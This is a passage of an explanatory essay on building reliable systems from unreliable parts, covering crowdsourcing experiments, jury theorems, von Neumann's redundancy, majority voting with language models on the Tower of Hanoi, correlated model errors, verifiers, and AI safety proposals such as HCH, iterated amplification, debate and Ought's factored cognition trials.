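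In a test on five documents, this procedure cut the text to between 78% and 90% of its original length. Shortening a paragraph cost $1.41 on average. Workers typically took 18.5 minutes to accept a job and then about two minutes to do it.

The team also measured how well the voters filtered the rewrites. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters removed 19 of these but let 18 through, and they also removed 15 that were fine. They were therefore wrong about 33 of the 126, or 26%, hardly better than the writers' error rate of 29%. About 20% of the rewrites the voters kept were ungrammatical.

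Proofreading went better. The researchers had found 49 errors in another five texts, and the crowd caught 33 of them and fixed 29. Microsoft Word's checker found 15. Nearly half of the corrections workers proposed were ungrammatical, but the final choice was usually right. Bernstein's team infers that workers are much better at checking than at writing. The figures for shortening don't support this, probably because the voters had a different task. In proofreading they picked the best of several corrections, which works if one is good and most voters recognise it, whereas in shortening they had to judge every rewrite correctly.

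The crowd found a grammatical mistake in the Soylent paper that Word's grammar checker, eight authors and six reviewers had all missed.

Some of the remaining mistakes came from dividing the work. In one technical passage, two workers shortened different parts of the same sentence without seeing each other's changes. One cut the main phrase and the other cut the phrase in brackets, so the two phrases no longer matched. Voting on each phrase separately could not have caught this, because each cut was reasonable by itself.

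### An article in 36 pieces

In 2011, Aniket Kittur and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built CrowdForge to have people who each worked for a few minutes write a whole article from scratch, rather than edit a text that was already coherent. One worker wrote an outline. Others each found a single fact for one of its headings, and further workers turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. The program then joined the paragraphs.

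The team produced five articles about New York this way, at an average of 36 small tasks and $3.26 each. For comparison, it paid eight people $3.05 each to write an entire article alone. Fifteen workers rated each article on a five-point scale. The group's articles averaged 4.01 and the individuals' 3.75, while the entry in Simple English Wikipedia, a version of the encyclopedia in plain language, got 3.95. The group's articles were also longer, at 658 words against 393, and varied less in quality.

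This is weak evidence that the group was more capable than its members. Someone paid three dollars for an article has little reason to spend an afternoon on it, so the people who wrote alone may have stopped early. When the team asked for a table comparing family cars, no worker would make one alone, even for more than the $3.70 the team paid a whole group. Dividing the work evidently helps to recruit people who will do only a little, which is useful but doesn't show that a group can do something no member could.

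CrowdForge also showed the value of combining answers instead of choosing among them. Twenty workers each wrote an outline for an article about an oil spill, and twenty others each combined three of these into a new one without adding anything of their own. In head-to-head comparisons, judges preferred the combined outline 61% of the time.

The outline was the weak point in the New York experiment. One worker wrote a bad outline, and every later worker filled it in faithfully. Unlike most such systems, CrowdForge lets workers make the plan, but later workers can't change it.

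In a commentary published with a later version of the Soylent paper, Kittur (2015) imagines 100 workers told to improve anything they find in a manuscript. They would duplicate effort and disagree, and none of them would have the whole argument in mind.

### When the plan has to change

Researchers at Stanford tried hiring skilled freelancers instead of people working for pennies on Mechanical Turk. Their "flash teams" of designers and programmers followed a fixed sequence of tasks, like an assembly line, and could do much harder work. But the teams kept failing when the goal was open-ended. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues thought this was because nobody could list all the necessary tasks before the work began.

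For *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) followed 22 workers in six teams that were building websites. The fixed plans helped people coordinate, but often stopped them from changing course when they learned something new. The researchers argue that every sufficiently complex goal requires such changes, so this limit of fixed plans may be fundamental. Six web projects are too few to establish that, although CrowdForge's bad outline is a small example of the same problem.

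Valentine and colleagues organized workers more like a company than an assembly line. Each worker has a role, such as interface designer, and a place in a hierarchy. Anyone can copy the current plan, change the tasks, roles or reporting lines in the copy, and send it to the person one level up, who accepts or rejects it. If an accepted change creates a new role, the software emails freelancers who have passed a test of the relevant skill and offers the job to the first to respond. Hiring took about 14 minutes.

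Three outside leaders used the system for six weeks each. One, a medical student, wanted a tablet application that would let ambulance crews report injuries on the way to hospital. User tests showed that the design didn't suit the most serious cases, so the team added 15 tasks to rework it. The student also needed someone who understood American medical privacy law. He couldn't find anyone on the freelance market, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt and had him learn the law.

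The other two projects produced a storytelling card game, for which a dozen freelance poets wrote verses, and a website for planning company workshops. All three projects were finished, and independent experts judged the results acceptable. Altogether, 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours, for about $89,000. They changed the plan 566 times, and the leaders of individual teams made about two-thirds of the changes. The experiment had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether an ordinary contractor with the same money would have done better.

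Simon wrote out every instruction his children followed. Later programmers left seeing and reading to people, but expected to handle dividing the work and combining the results themselves. On complex work they had to hand over much of that too, because knowing when a plan has gone wrong also takes judgement that nobody could write down in advance. The program was left mostly with hiring people and keeping good records.

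### Language models in the workers' place

Language models now do much of the work that these systems gave to people. Shortening a three-paragraph blog post with Soylent took 158 workers and $4.57, whereas any current language model can do it in seconds. *Are Large Language Models the future crowd workers of Linguistics?* (2025) cites several studies in which models matched or outperformed crowd workers on language tasks. Results were much less consistent when students rebuilt whole crowd procedures with language models for a course assignment, and depended heavily on the complexity of the task.

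Amazon used to advertise Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence", because it looked like a machine but people did the work. Some of that work may now be done by language models. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports an experiment in which crowd workers summarised medical abstracts, and estimates that between 33% and 46% of them used a language model. A programmer who pays for human judgement may therefore get a model's answer instead.

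People also produced some of the data used to train computers to do this work in their place. Von Ahn wanted to use the ESP Game's labels to train computers to recognise objects. Workers on Mechanical Turk later labelled the pictures in ImageNet, the collection researchers used for the 2012 breakthrough in object recognition.

Procedures designed for crowd workers are now also used with language models. In *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues (2023) reviewed 107 papers on crowd procedures and on chains of language model calls, in which the output of one call goes into the next. They then rebuilt three of the crowd systems with a language model in every role, including Soylent's text shortener and a system for writing short stories. Readers preferred the stories from the chain to those the model wrote in a single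 step, so dividing the work can still help when language models do it.

The model needed more explicit prompting than the crowd to produce varied ideas. Five answers from one model differ mainly because the software picks some words at random, whereas five people bring different backgrounds to a question. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that designers have to allow for a model's limited ability to check its own work. Soylent could stop workers from voting on their own rewrites, which is impossible when one model fills every role.

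## How unreliable parts can make a reliable whole

In the CrowdForge experiment, one worker's bad outline spoiled an article even though the later workers did their parts properly. Any system built from people or AI models has this weakness, because each step is another chance to make a mistake that carries into later steps. A builder can give the same step to several people or models and compare their answers, or check each answer another way. Comparing works only if they don't all make the same mistakes, and checking works only if the check rarely passes a wrong answer.

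### Long chains of steps

Suppose each step goes right with probability p, mistakes fall independently, and a single mistake ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability:

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If each step succeeds with probability p = 99%, all the steps in a 100-step task succeed about 37% of the time, and all the steps in a 1,000-step task succeed about once in 23,000 attempts. For a million-step task to have an even chance of success, the parts can make no more than about one mistake per 1.4 million steps.

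The formula is too pessimistic for work that people can correct as they go. A translator who picks the wrong word on page 3 can fix it on rereading, and even if nobody notices, the rest of the book is still usable. The formula fits best when each step needs the exact result of the one before, as in a long calculation.

On tasks like that, language models behave much as the formula predicts. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes tests in which models had to apply an exact method to longer and longer problems. Their accuracy fell along the curve expected if small random errors were accumulating, so they could probably still follow the method. This is good news for anyone building a reliable system from such models, because random errors are the easiest kind to remove.

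### Voting

In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how reliable a majority vote is. Suppose three jurors each have an independent 60% chance of reaching the right verdict. All three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 such jurors, the majority is right about 98% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. But if each juror is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time.

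Those figures are for two possible verdicts. When there are many possible answers, the most popular one can be right even if most voters are wrong. If 40% of voters tend to pick the right answer and the rest are spread over ten wrong ones, the right answer usually wins.

The theorem is easy to misapply, because being right 60% of the time has to mean having a 60% chance of being right on the particular question being voted on. Suppose 101 people take a quiz of 100 questions, and they all know the same 60 answers and share the same wrong beliefs about the other 40. Each person scores 60%, and a majority vote also scores 60%.

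Jurors also hear the same evidence. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that this violates Condorcet's independence condition in practically every courtroom and in many panels of experts. If a witness has lied convincingly, adding a thousand jurors would not correct the error, because they would all hear the same lie.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between the theorem's two conditions, independence and competence. For example, once the evidence in a single case is held fixed, the jurors' remaining mistakes may be independent. But if that evidence is misleading, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding jurors makes a wrong verdict more likely.

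### When the counter can fail too

Condorcet assumed that someone counts the votes correctly. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956. He asked whether a computer could work reliably if every component sometimes failed, including those that counted the votes.

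Take three copies of a machine, each wrong with probability x, and send their outputs to a component that reports the majority but malfunctions with probability e. If the copies fail independently, the new error rate is:

e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

The last bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If e is 1% and x is 10%, the combined error is 3.7%. Combining three of these improved machines in the same way lowers it to 1.4%, and further repetitions settle just above 1%. The error can't fall below e, because the last component to handle the answer can always fail. If e is more than one sixth, each repetition pushes the error towards 50%.

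In von Neumann's first general design of this kind, the number of components roughly tripled with each successive operation in a calculation, so 160 operations in a row would take about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components, far too many to build.

Von Neumann's better design, multiplexing, replaces each wire with a large bundle. A bundle counts as a yes if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal, and as a no if at most 7% do. After each operation, extra components take majorities among small groups of wires, which brings a bundle at 90% back towards 100%. For this to work, each component must fail less than about 1.07% of the time. In his example, a computer has 2,500 vacuum tubes that each fail once in 200 operations. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle. With 25% more wires, it would be 1,600 times as reliable.

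The design also has to shuffle the wires between stages, because wires that split from the same source carry the same mistake, and a majority vote among three of them would only repeat it. Von Neumann warned that without shuffling, a machine could preserve its errors.

According to Gacs and Reif (1988), a design of this kind replaces n perfect components with a number of unreliable ones proportional to n log n. So the number of unreliable components needed to replace each perfect one rises only slowly as the machine gets bigger.

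In a system of AI models, an ordinary program can count votes almost without error, so the limit of one sixth seldom matters. It does matter when a person or model has to decide whether two differently worded answers agree.

### A million steps in a row

Suppose a task consists of a million yes-or-no decisions, and each voter gets each one wrong 1% of the time. A nine-way vote fails only if at least five voters are wrong. There are 126 ways to choose five of the nine, so the chance is about:

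126 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.000000012

That is about 1.2 in 100 million. Smaller votes are much less use for a task of this length.

| Voters per step | Chance that the vote is wrong | Chance that all million steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3 in 10,000 | Practically zero |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 19,000 |
| 7 | 3.4 in 10 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1.2 in 100 million | 99% |

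Using nine voters takes nine times the work, but it turns near-certain failure into near-certain success if the voters' mistakes are independent. If all nine voters instead share the same mistake on one step in a thousand, the vote will be unanimous and wrong on about 1,000 of the million steps, and the chance of finishing without an error is less than 1 in 10⁴³⁰. Even if they shared a mistake on only one step in a million, the task would succeed only 36% of the time, and adding more voters who make the same mistakes wouldn't help.

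### The Tower of Hanoi experiment

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models on the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from Cognizant, where most of the team worked, reports that leading reasoning models of the time failed completely beyond about eight disks when they tried to write out the whole solution.

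The team gave each move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a simple method. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model should move the smallest disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replied with its move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call.

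For each move, the software kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. This is more economical than a vote of fixed size. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the wrong one gets k votes ahead first is:

1 ÷ (1 + (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵏ)

At p = 99%, requiring a lead of four votes reduces the error to about 1 in 96 million. That is slightly better than the nine-way vote above, but takes only about four votes on average, because the first four usually agree.

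The software also threw away any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, while shorter ones had an error rate on the order of 1 in 1,000. In one long reply, the model misread the position, found three legal moves where the method guarantees only one, and kept contradicting itself until it ran out of space.

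The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move needed at least three valid answers, so the task took more than 3.1 million answers in total. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini because they estimated from a small sample that it would save thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long costs a little more than ten times as much.

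Giving each call a single move was essential. If a call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, hardly any two replies would match. By the paper's formula, each move would cost about 23,000 times as much for the same lead.

The move at step 10,241 nearly went wrong. The right move was to shift disk 2, but some replies treated the wrong end of a list as the top of the stack and moved disk 13 instead. The right answer got far enough ahead only after 18 votes. In the published samples, two replies that made the same wrong move wrote the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as different answers, which luckily split the wrong move's votes.

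The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, a few lines described everything the model needed to know, and a program could check whether two answers were identical. The moves were all about equally hard, and the error rate stayed steady as the researchers added disks. They also knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate before they started. When they ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it got no move wrong both times.

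A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle perfectly, so the experiment shows that unreliable models can reliably carry out a known plan, but not that they can find one. In a smaller trial, Meyerson and colleagues let the models divide up the work themselves. The system multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers without a mistake and was right 95% of the time with six-digit numbers. Arithmetic is also easy to break into steps, so this is only modest progress towards solving problems whose steps nobody knows.

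### How often models share mistakes

On harder questions, models' mistakes overlap much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another comparison, of 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected by chance.

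Models from the same company tended to share more mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair from two companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Replacing every part with a better one may therefore reduce the benefit of voting.

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would tend to choose them too. But the builder has the same problem whether the wrong answers overlap because of similar training or because the question is tempting to get wrong.

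Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a vote loses. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority counted as the right answer. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth with a standard formula:

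k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their mistakes, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The nine models had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be equivalent to less than 2.6.

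The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. Independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Even when the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of weighing the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

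People did better on the same measure, at 5.8 independent votes. But the comparison favours them because people also set the right answers, so a mistake that most people share counts as correct. Some of the models' shared mistakes may also come only from using the word "contradiction" more loosely. In about half of the cases where all nine were wrong, they reported a contradiction where most people didn't. However, in Su and colleagues' tests, three adults had agreed on the answers to the picture questions that all eight models failed, so the models were clearly wrong on those.

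### Training parts to differ

A builder who trains the parts can make them differ on purpose. Boosting does this with weak learners, which are programs that study labelled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and find rules that do slightly better than guessing. Robert Schapire's *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) introduced boosting to answer the open question in machine learning theory of whether weak learners could always be combined into a rule as accurate as anyone wanted.

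The obvious method is to run the learner many times and let the resulting rules vote. Another researcher had already given a convincing argument against this, and the quiz example suggests why, since rules that all fail on the same emails gain nothing from a vote. Schapire's method changes the examples instead:

1. The learner studies ordinary examples and produces a first rule.
2. It then studies a new set, in which the first rule is right on half the examples and wrong on the other half. The first rule is no better than a coin toss on this set, so the learner has to find something new.
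3. Finally, it studies only examples on which the first two rules disagree.

The combined rule takes the majority vote of the three. If each rule is wrong on at most a fraction x of the examples it was trained for, the majority is wrong on at most 3x² − 2x³ of the original examples. The same formula applies to three independent voters, so careful training can replace the independence that Condorcet had to assume. A builder can then treat the combined rule as a new learner and repeat the procedure. Starting from 40%, the error falls to 35% after one round and about 0.24% after six, when the system contains up to 729 simple rules.

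But boosting works only if the learner does better than guessing on every possible mixture of examples, including one made up entirely of cases that earlier rules got wrong. A program that can't tell a cup from its shadow doesn't meet this condition, so boosting won't help.

Boosting also needs examples with known answers to identify which cases the first rule got wrong. For a new problem without such examples, the builder needs another way to recognise a right answer.

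### Choosing among many answers

If a verifier can recognise a right answer, the parts no longer have to be right most of the time. Suppose a model solves a problem in only 1% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. A vote among the attempts would probably choose a common wrong answer, but a perfect verifier would find the right answer even if only one attempt produced it. A proof checker is close to a perfect verifier.

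Most verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers. Let t be the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Among the answers that pass, the share that are right is:

tp ÷ (tp + f(1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of being right, a verifier that accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones will accept about as many wrong answers as right ones. The system's success rate then levels off at about 50%, however many attempts it makes.

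| Attempts | Success with a perfect verifier | Success if 1% of wrong answers pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 50% |

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a general version of this pattern. False acceptances lower the average success rate by at most the number of attempts times the verifier's false-acceptance rate, so with few attempts a slightly faulty verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. With many attempts, the verifier's accuracy limits the success rate. A verifier can therefore look much better in an experiment with ten attempts than it will with a thousand.

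An imperfect verifier limits accuracy most on the hardest problems. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 9% of the accepted answers are right. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same effect in training models on mathematics. When human experts rechecked answers that had passed an automatic verifier, they found more false ones among problems that had taken more attempts. Language models acting as judges missed some of these false answers and underestimated how unreliable the verifier was.

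A verifier's results depend heavily on the quality of what it receives. Soylent's voters accepted about half of the ungrammatical rewrites, but the final text was mostly good because most of the rewrites had been good. If only one rewrite in 100 had been good, fewer than 2% of those they accepted would have been good.

Asking the same verifier again helps if its mistakes are random, but a model that accepts a bad argument once will often accept it again. *FUSE* (2026) uses this to explain an earlier finding that running a strong verifier five times is usually no better than running it once. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, repetition can even do harm if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a model's repeated agreement with itself is not evidence that its judgments are sound.

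Mistakes do more damage when a system stores the answers it accepts and builds on them. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of discovery by AI, shows how a stored wrong answer can influence later answers, so that the error keeps coming back. The remedy is stricter checking, which may take far more resources than producing the answers. A chemist who can test ten compounds a week gains little from a model that proposes a million, unless a faster test can narrow them down first.

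## Splitting a hard problem into questions one person can answer

In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the researchers gave the models a complete method, and each model only had to carry out one step. Most hard problems don't come with a method. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a system in which the people who answer the questions also decide how to split them, so nobody has to plan the whole job in advance.

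### People who consult people like themselves

Christiano first described the system in 2016 and called it HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The acronym contains itself because the procedure does too. A person receives a question and has a limited time to answer it, but can put smaller questions to assistants. Each assistant is the same kind of person, with the same time limit and the same sort of assistants. Everyone follows these instructions:

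1. Read the question Q. If you can answer it alone, do so and stop.
2. Otherwise, write some smaller questions, Q₁ to Qₖ, that would help.
3. Give each one to a new person, who follows these same instructions.
4. Use their answers to write an answer to Q.

If H stands for what one person writes after reading a question and some answers, the whole procedure is:

HCH(Q) = H(Q, HCH(Q₁), …, HCH(Qₖ))

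Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transport. Suppose the choice is between a tram and bus lanes. The person given the whole problem asks which would serve passengers better, which would cost less, and what could go wrong with each.

The person who gets the question about cost splits it again. One assistant finds that the tram would cost $900 million to build and the bus lanes $300 million. Another finds that the tram would cost $20 million a year to run and the buses $50 million. A third, asked how to compare money spent now with money spent later, replies that the city borrows at 5% interest, so paying $1 million a year for 30 years is equivalent to paying about $15.4 million today. Over 30 years, the tram then costs about $1.21 billion in today's money and the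 buses about $1.07 billion, so the buses are cheaper. Without the third answer, the totals would have been $1.5 billion for the tram and $1.8 billion for the buses, and the tram would have looked cheaper.

The person at the top hears only that the buses are cheaper, and weighs this against the other two answers. If the person in the middle had not thought to ask about interest, they would have answered that the tram was cheaper, and the person at the top could not have noticed the mistake.

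### A million people in seven hours

If everyone asks ten questions and there are six levels below the top, the tree contains:

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111 people

Suppose the million people at the bottom each spend an hour answering their question, and everyone above them spends half an hour splitting a question and half an hour combining the answers. All the people on one level work at the same time, so the questions take three hours to reach the bottom, answering them takes an hour, and combining the answers takes another three. The person at the top has an answer after seven hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 550 years to do the same work. Another level at the bottom would add ten million people but only one hour.

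The time stays short only if people can ask all ten questions at once. If each question depends on the answer to the one before, at every level, only one person can work at a time. The tree then takes 1,111,111 hours, as long as it would take one person working alone.

### What a perfect tree could solve

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows as the question gets longer. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

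Deciding who wins a board game is a typical PSPACE problem. A game without draws that lasts 40 moves, with ten legal moves each time, can be played in 10⁴⁰ ways, too many for anyone to check. In HCH, a person who receives a position lists the ten positions that could follow and asks an assistant about each one: "Can the player whose turn it is force a win from here?" If any assistant says no, the original player can move to that position and win, so the person answers yes. If all ten say yes, the person answers no. Each assistant does the same until the game is over, when the rules determine who has won. With one level of assistants for each move, the tree plays perfectly, even though nobody in it knows any strategy.

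The post *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* proves the general result that if each person can do any polynomial-time task, HCH can solve every problem in PSPACE. Computer scientists generally believe that this is far more than one person could solve alone in polynomial time, though nobody has proved it.

A follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends the result to every problem that a computer can solve in an exponential number of steps. A person finds out what a computation looks like at a given step by asking assistants what it looked like one step earlier. The extra power comes from the depth of the resulting tree of questions. A step number with 50 digits fits on one line, but a question about that step could lead to a chain of questions with nearly 10⁵⁰ levels.

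Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already shown in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that two AI systems can also reach PSPACE by arguing in front of a judge. In the board game, one debater names a move it thinks wins, the other names its best reply, and so on. The judge only has to check one game of 40 moves instead of 10⁴⁰ possible games. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that the judge can read just part of the debate. For any problem that such a debate can settle, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

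These proofs assume that there are enough people for the tree and that none of them makes a mistake. They also treat a person as a polynomial-time computer, which is a poor model. One participant in the discussion under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* could solve a small example of a puzzle that is very hard in general, but couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, although that takes only polynomial time. *AI safety via debate* calls its own results "analogies only".

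A reader of Christiano's post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out that if the levels never end, more than one pattern of behaviour may satisfy the definition of HCH. For example, if everyone repeats what an assistant says, any answer is consistent with the rules. Limiting the number of levels solves this, because the people at the bottom have to answer for themselves.

A more serious limitation is that the proofs for HCH show how much people could do if they split problems perfectly, but not that people would know how to split them. In the proofs, each person carries out a small step of a computer program and passes the result on. Dneprov's mathematicians did the same in their stadium, but they needed a professor to write the program first.

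### Training a model to imitate the tree

Nobody can hire a million people for every question. Christiano's practical proposal is iterated amplification, which trains a model to give the answer the tree would have given:

1. A person receives a question, puts several smaller questions to the current model, and uses its replies to write an answer.
2. Developers train the model to produce that answer by itself.
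3. The person starts again with the improved model as an assistant.

At first the model's replies are useless, so it can learn only what the person can answer alone. In the second round, the model's replies are about as good as one unaided person's, and the model learns to match a person with that help. If the person asks ten questions each time and the model imitates perfectly, it matches the tree of 1,111,111 people after seven rounds. Each training example still needs only one person and ten replies from the model.

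In tests by Christiano and colleagues, the model always did slightly worse than the combination it was learning to imitate. However, the finished model doesn't have to work through the smaller questions separately, which can be very inefficient. It may find a quicker way to the answer.

The researchers tried the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a table gives a next symbol for each of 64 symbols, and the model has to find the symbol you reach after following the table for up to 63 steps. You can answer a 40-step question by asking where the first 20 steps lead, and then where 20 more lead from there. Another puzzle asks for the shortest route between two points in a network.

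With iterated amplification, the model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of examples for the model trained on correct answers, because splitting a question is much simpler to learn than solving it.

But a short program gave those demonstrations in place of a person. The experiment shows that the training method can work when somebody already knows a good way to split the problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems.

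### Ten minutes each

Ought, a research non-profit, set out to test whether people can solve a complex problem by dividing it into small parts, each of which someone can handle without knowing the rest. It called this idea factored cognition.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes trials in which programmers took turns at puzzles from Project Euler, which need both mathematics and code. Each player worked for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who hadn't seen any of the work. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle.

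Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per puzzle, long enough for one person to solve many of them. But the time was spread unevenly, and only 25 puzzles had more than five players.

The longest chain had 41 players, who spent nearly seven hours on one puzzle. They made good progress, but one line of the code was still wrong when the last player finished. Finding such a mistake usually requires understanding both the puzzle and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

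One player recalled opening a ten-page document and only having time to read it. The same player made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. Reading time can make a relay very slow. If each player reads for eight minutes and works for two, an hour of work takes 30 players five hours. As the notes grow, reading takes up those two minutes as well.

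Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and they think practice might have helped. Goldhaber later said the trials hadn't been particularly informative, because the puzzles, the players or the software could have caused the poor results. People in a relay also work one after another, so nobody could hand out ten questions at once. Ought did not continue the relay, and in 2019 it moved to software called Mosaic, in which people worked on separate branches of a tree of questions and saw only their own question.

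### Judging an argument in pieces

Ought also switched from dividing the work of answering a question to dividing the work of checking an answer. Ought (2020) tested this with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and built the best case for it from smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Then judges who hadn't read the review each assessed one step of the argument. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

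| What the judges had to go on | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations | 69% |

There were only 49 claims, so the difference between the last two rows is about two claims. Ought also chose the pass marks after seeing the results. With three other settings, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their opinions.

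The individual mistakes are more informative. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The quotations supporting it called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the critic meant immature adults. The whole review made this clear, partly by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate, but no short quotation did. Another review praised a film in a passage describing a series of miserable things that happen to the main character, but no single sentence in the passage expressed that praise.

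Ought hoped that larger trees could handle such cases. A reader who had found nothing more recent asked under its *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* whether this was the final report on the experiments. By April 2022, according to LessWrong's page *Ought*, the organisation was arguing that developers should supervise an AI system's process, not just its outcomes. It still wanted to divide reasoning into steps that people could check, but machine learning systems would now do the reasoning.

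### Helpers who last one day

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Christiano to explain how short-lived helpers could jointly learn something that takes an expert years. The helpers are short-lived because developers can collect many training examples of what a person does in a day but few of what a person does in a year.

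Yudkowsky imagines bright helpers who each have a single day and know only arithmetic at the start, though they can learn algebra by the end. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. The basic idea behind the method is the second derivative, which people can understand by thinking of acceleration. But he knows of no everyday comparison that would explain the whole method well enough for someone to design with it.

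Good notes don't obviously help. A thousand helpers could write an excellent calculus textbook, but each new reader would start from arithmetic and have only a day, so nobody would finish a course that takes 100 days.

The helpers could still follow rules they don't understand to run a program that does the inventing. Yudkowsky compares them to an "immortal dog" trained to operate a computer. The intelligence would then be in the program, and the helpers' good intentions would not make the system safe, because none of them could tell what the program was doing. The complexity proofs don't answer this objection, because their helpers also follow rules they don't understand.

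Christiano accepted that these were real difficulties. He agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but expected that even people who each had little time would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought the dispute was about how far mental work can be divided, and wanted to settle it by testing simple tasks on which the two disagreed.

Ought's relay is the closest thing to such a test with people, and its results somewhat favour Yudkowsky's view. But a chain of 41 people provides little evidence about how a tree of a million would perform. The calculus example is also less of a problem for today's language models, because every copy already knows calculus when it starts work. Helpers who start afresh each day would still struggle with a new idea that takes weeks of gradual progress to understand.

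### Why companies are bad at it

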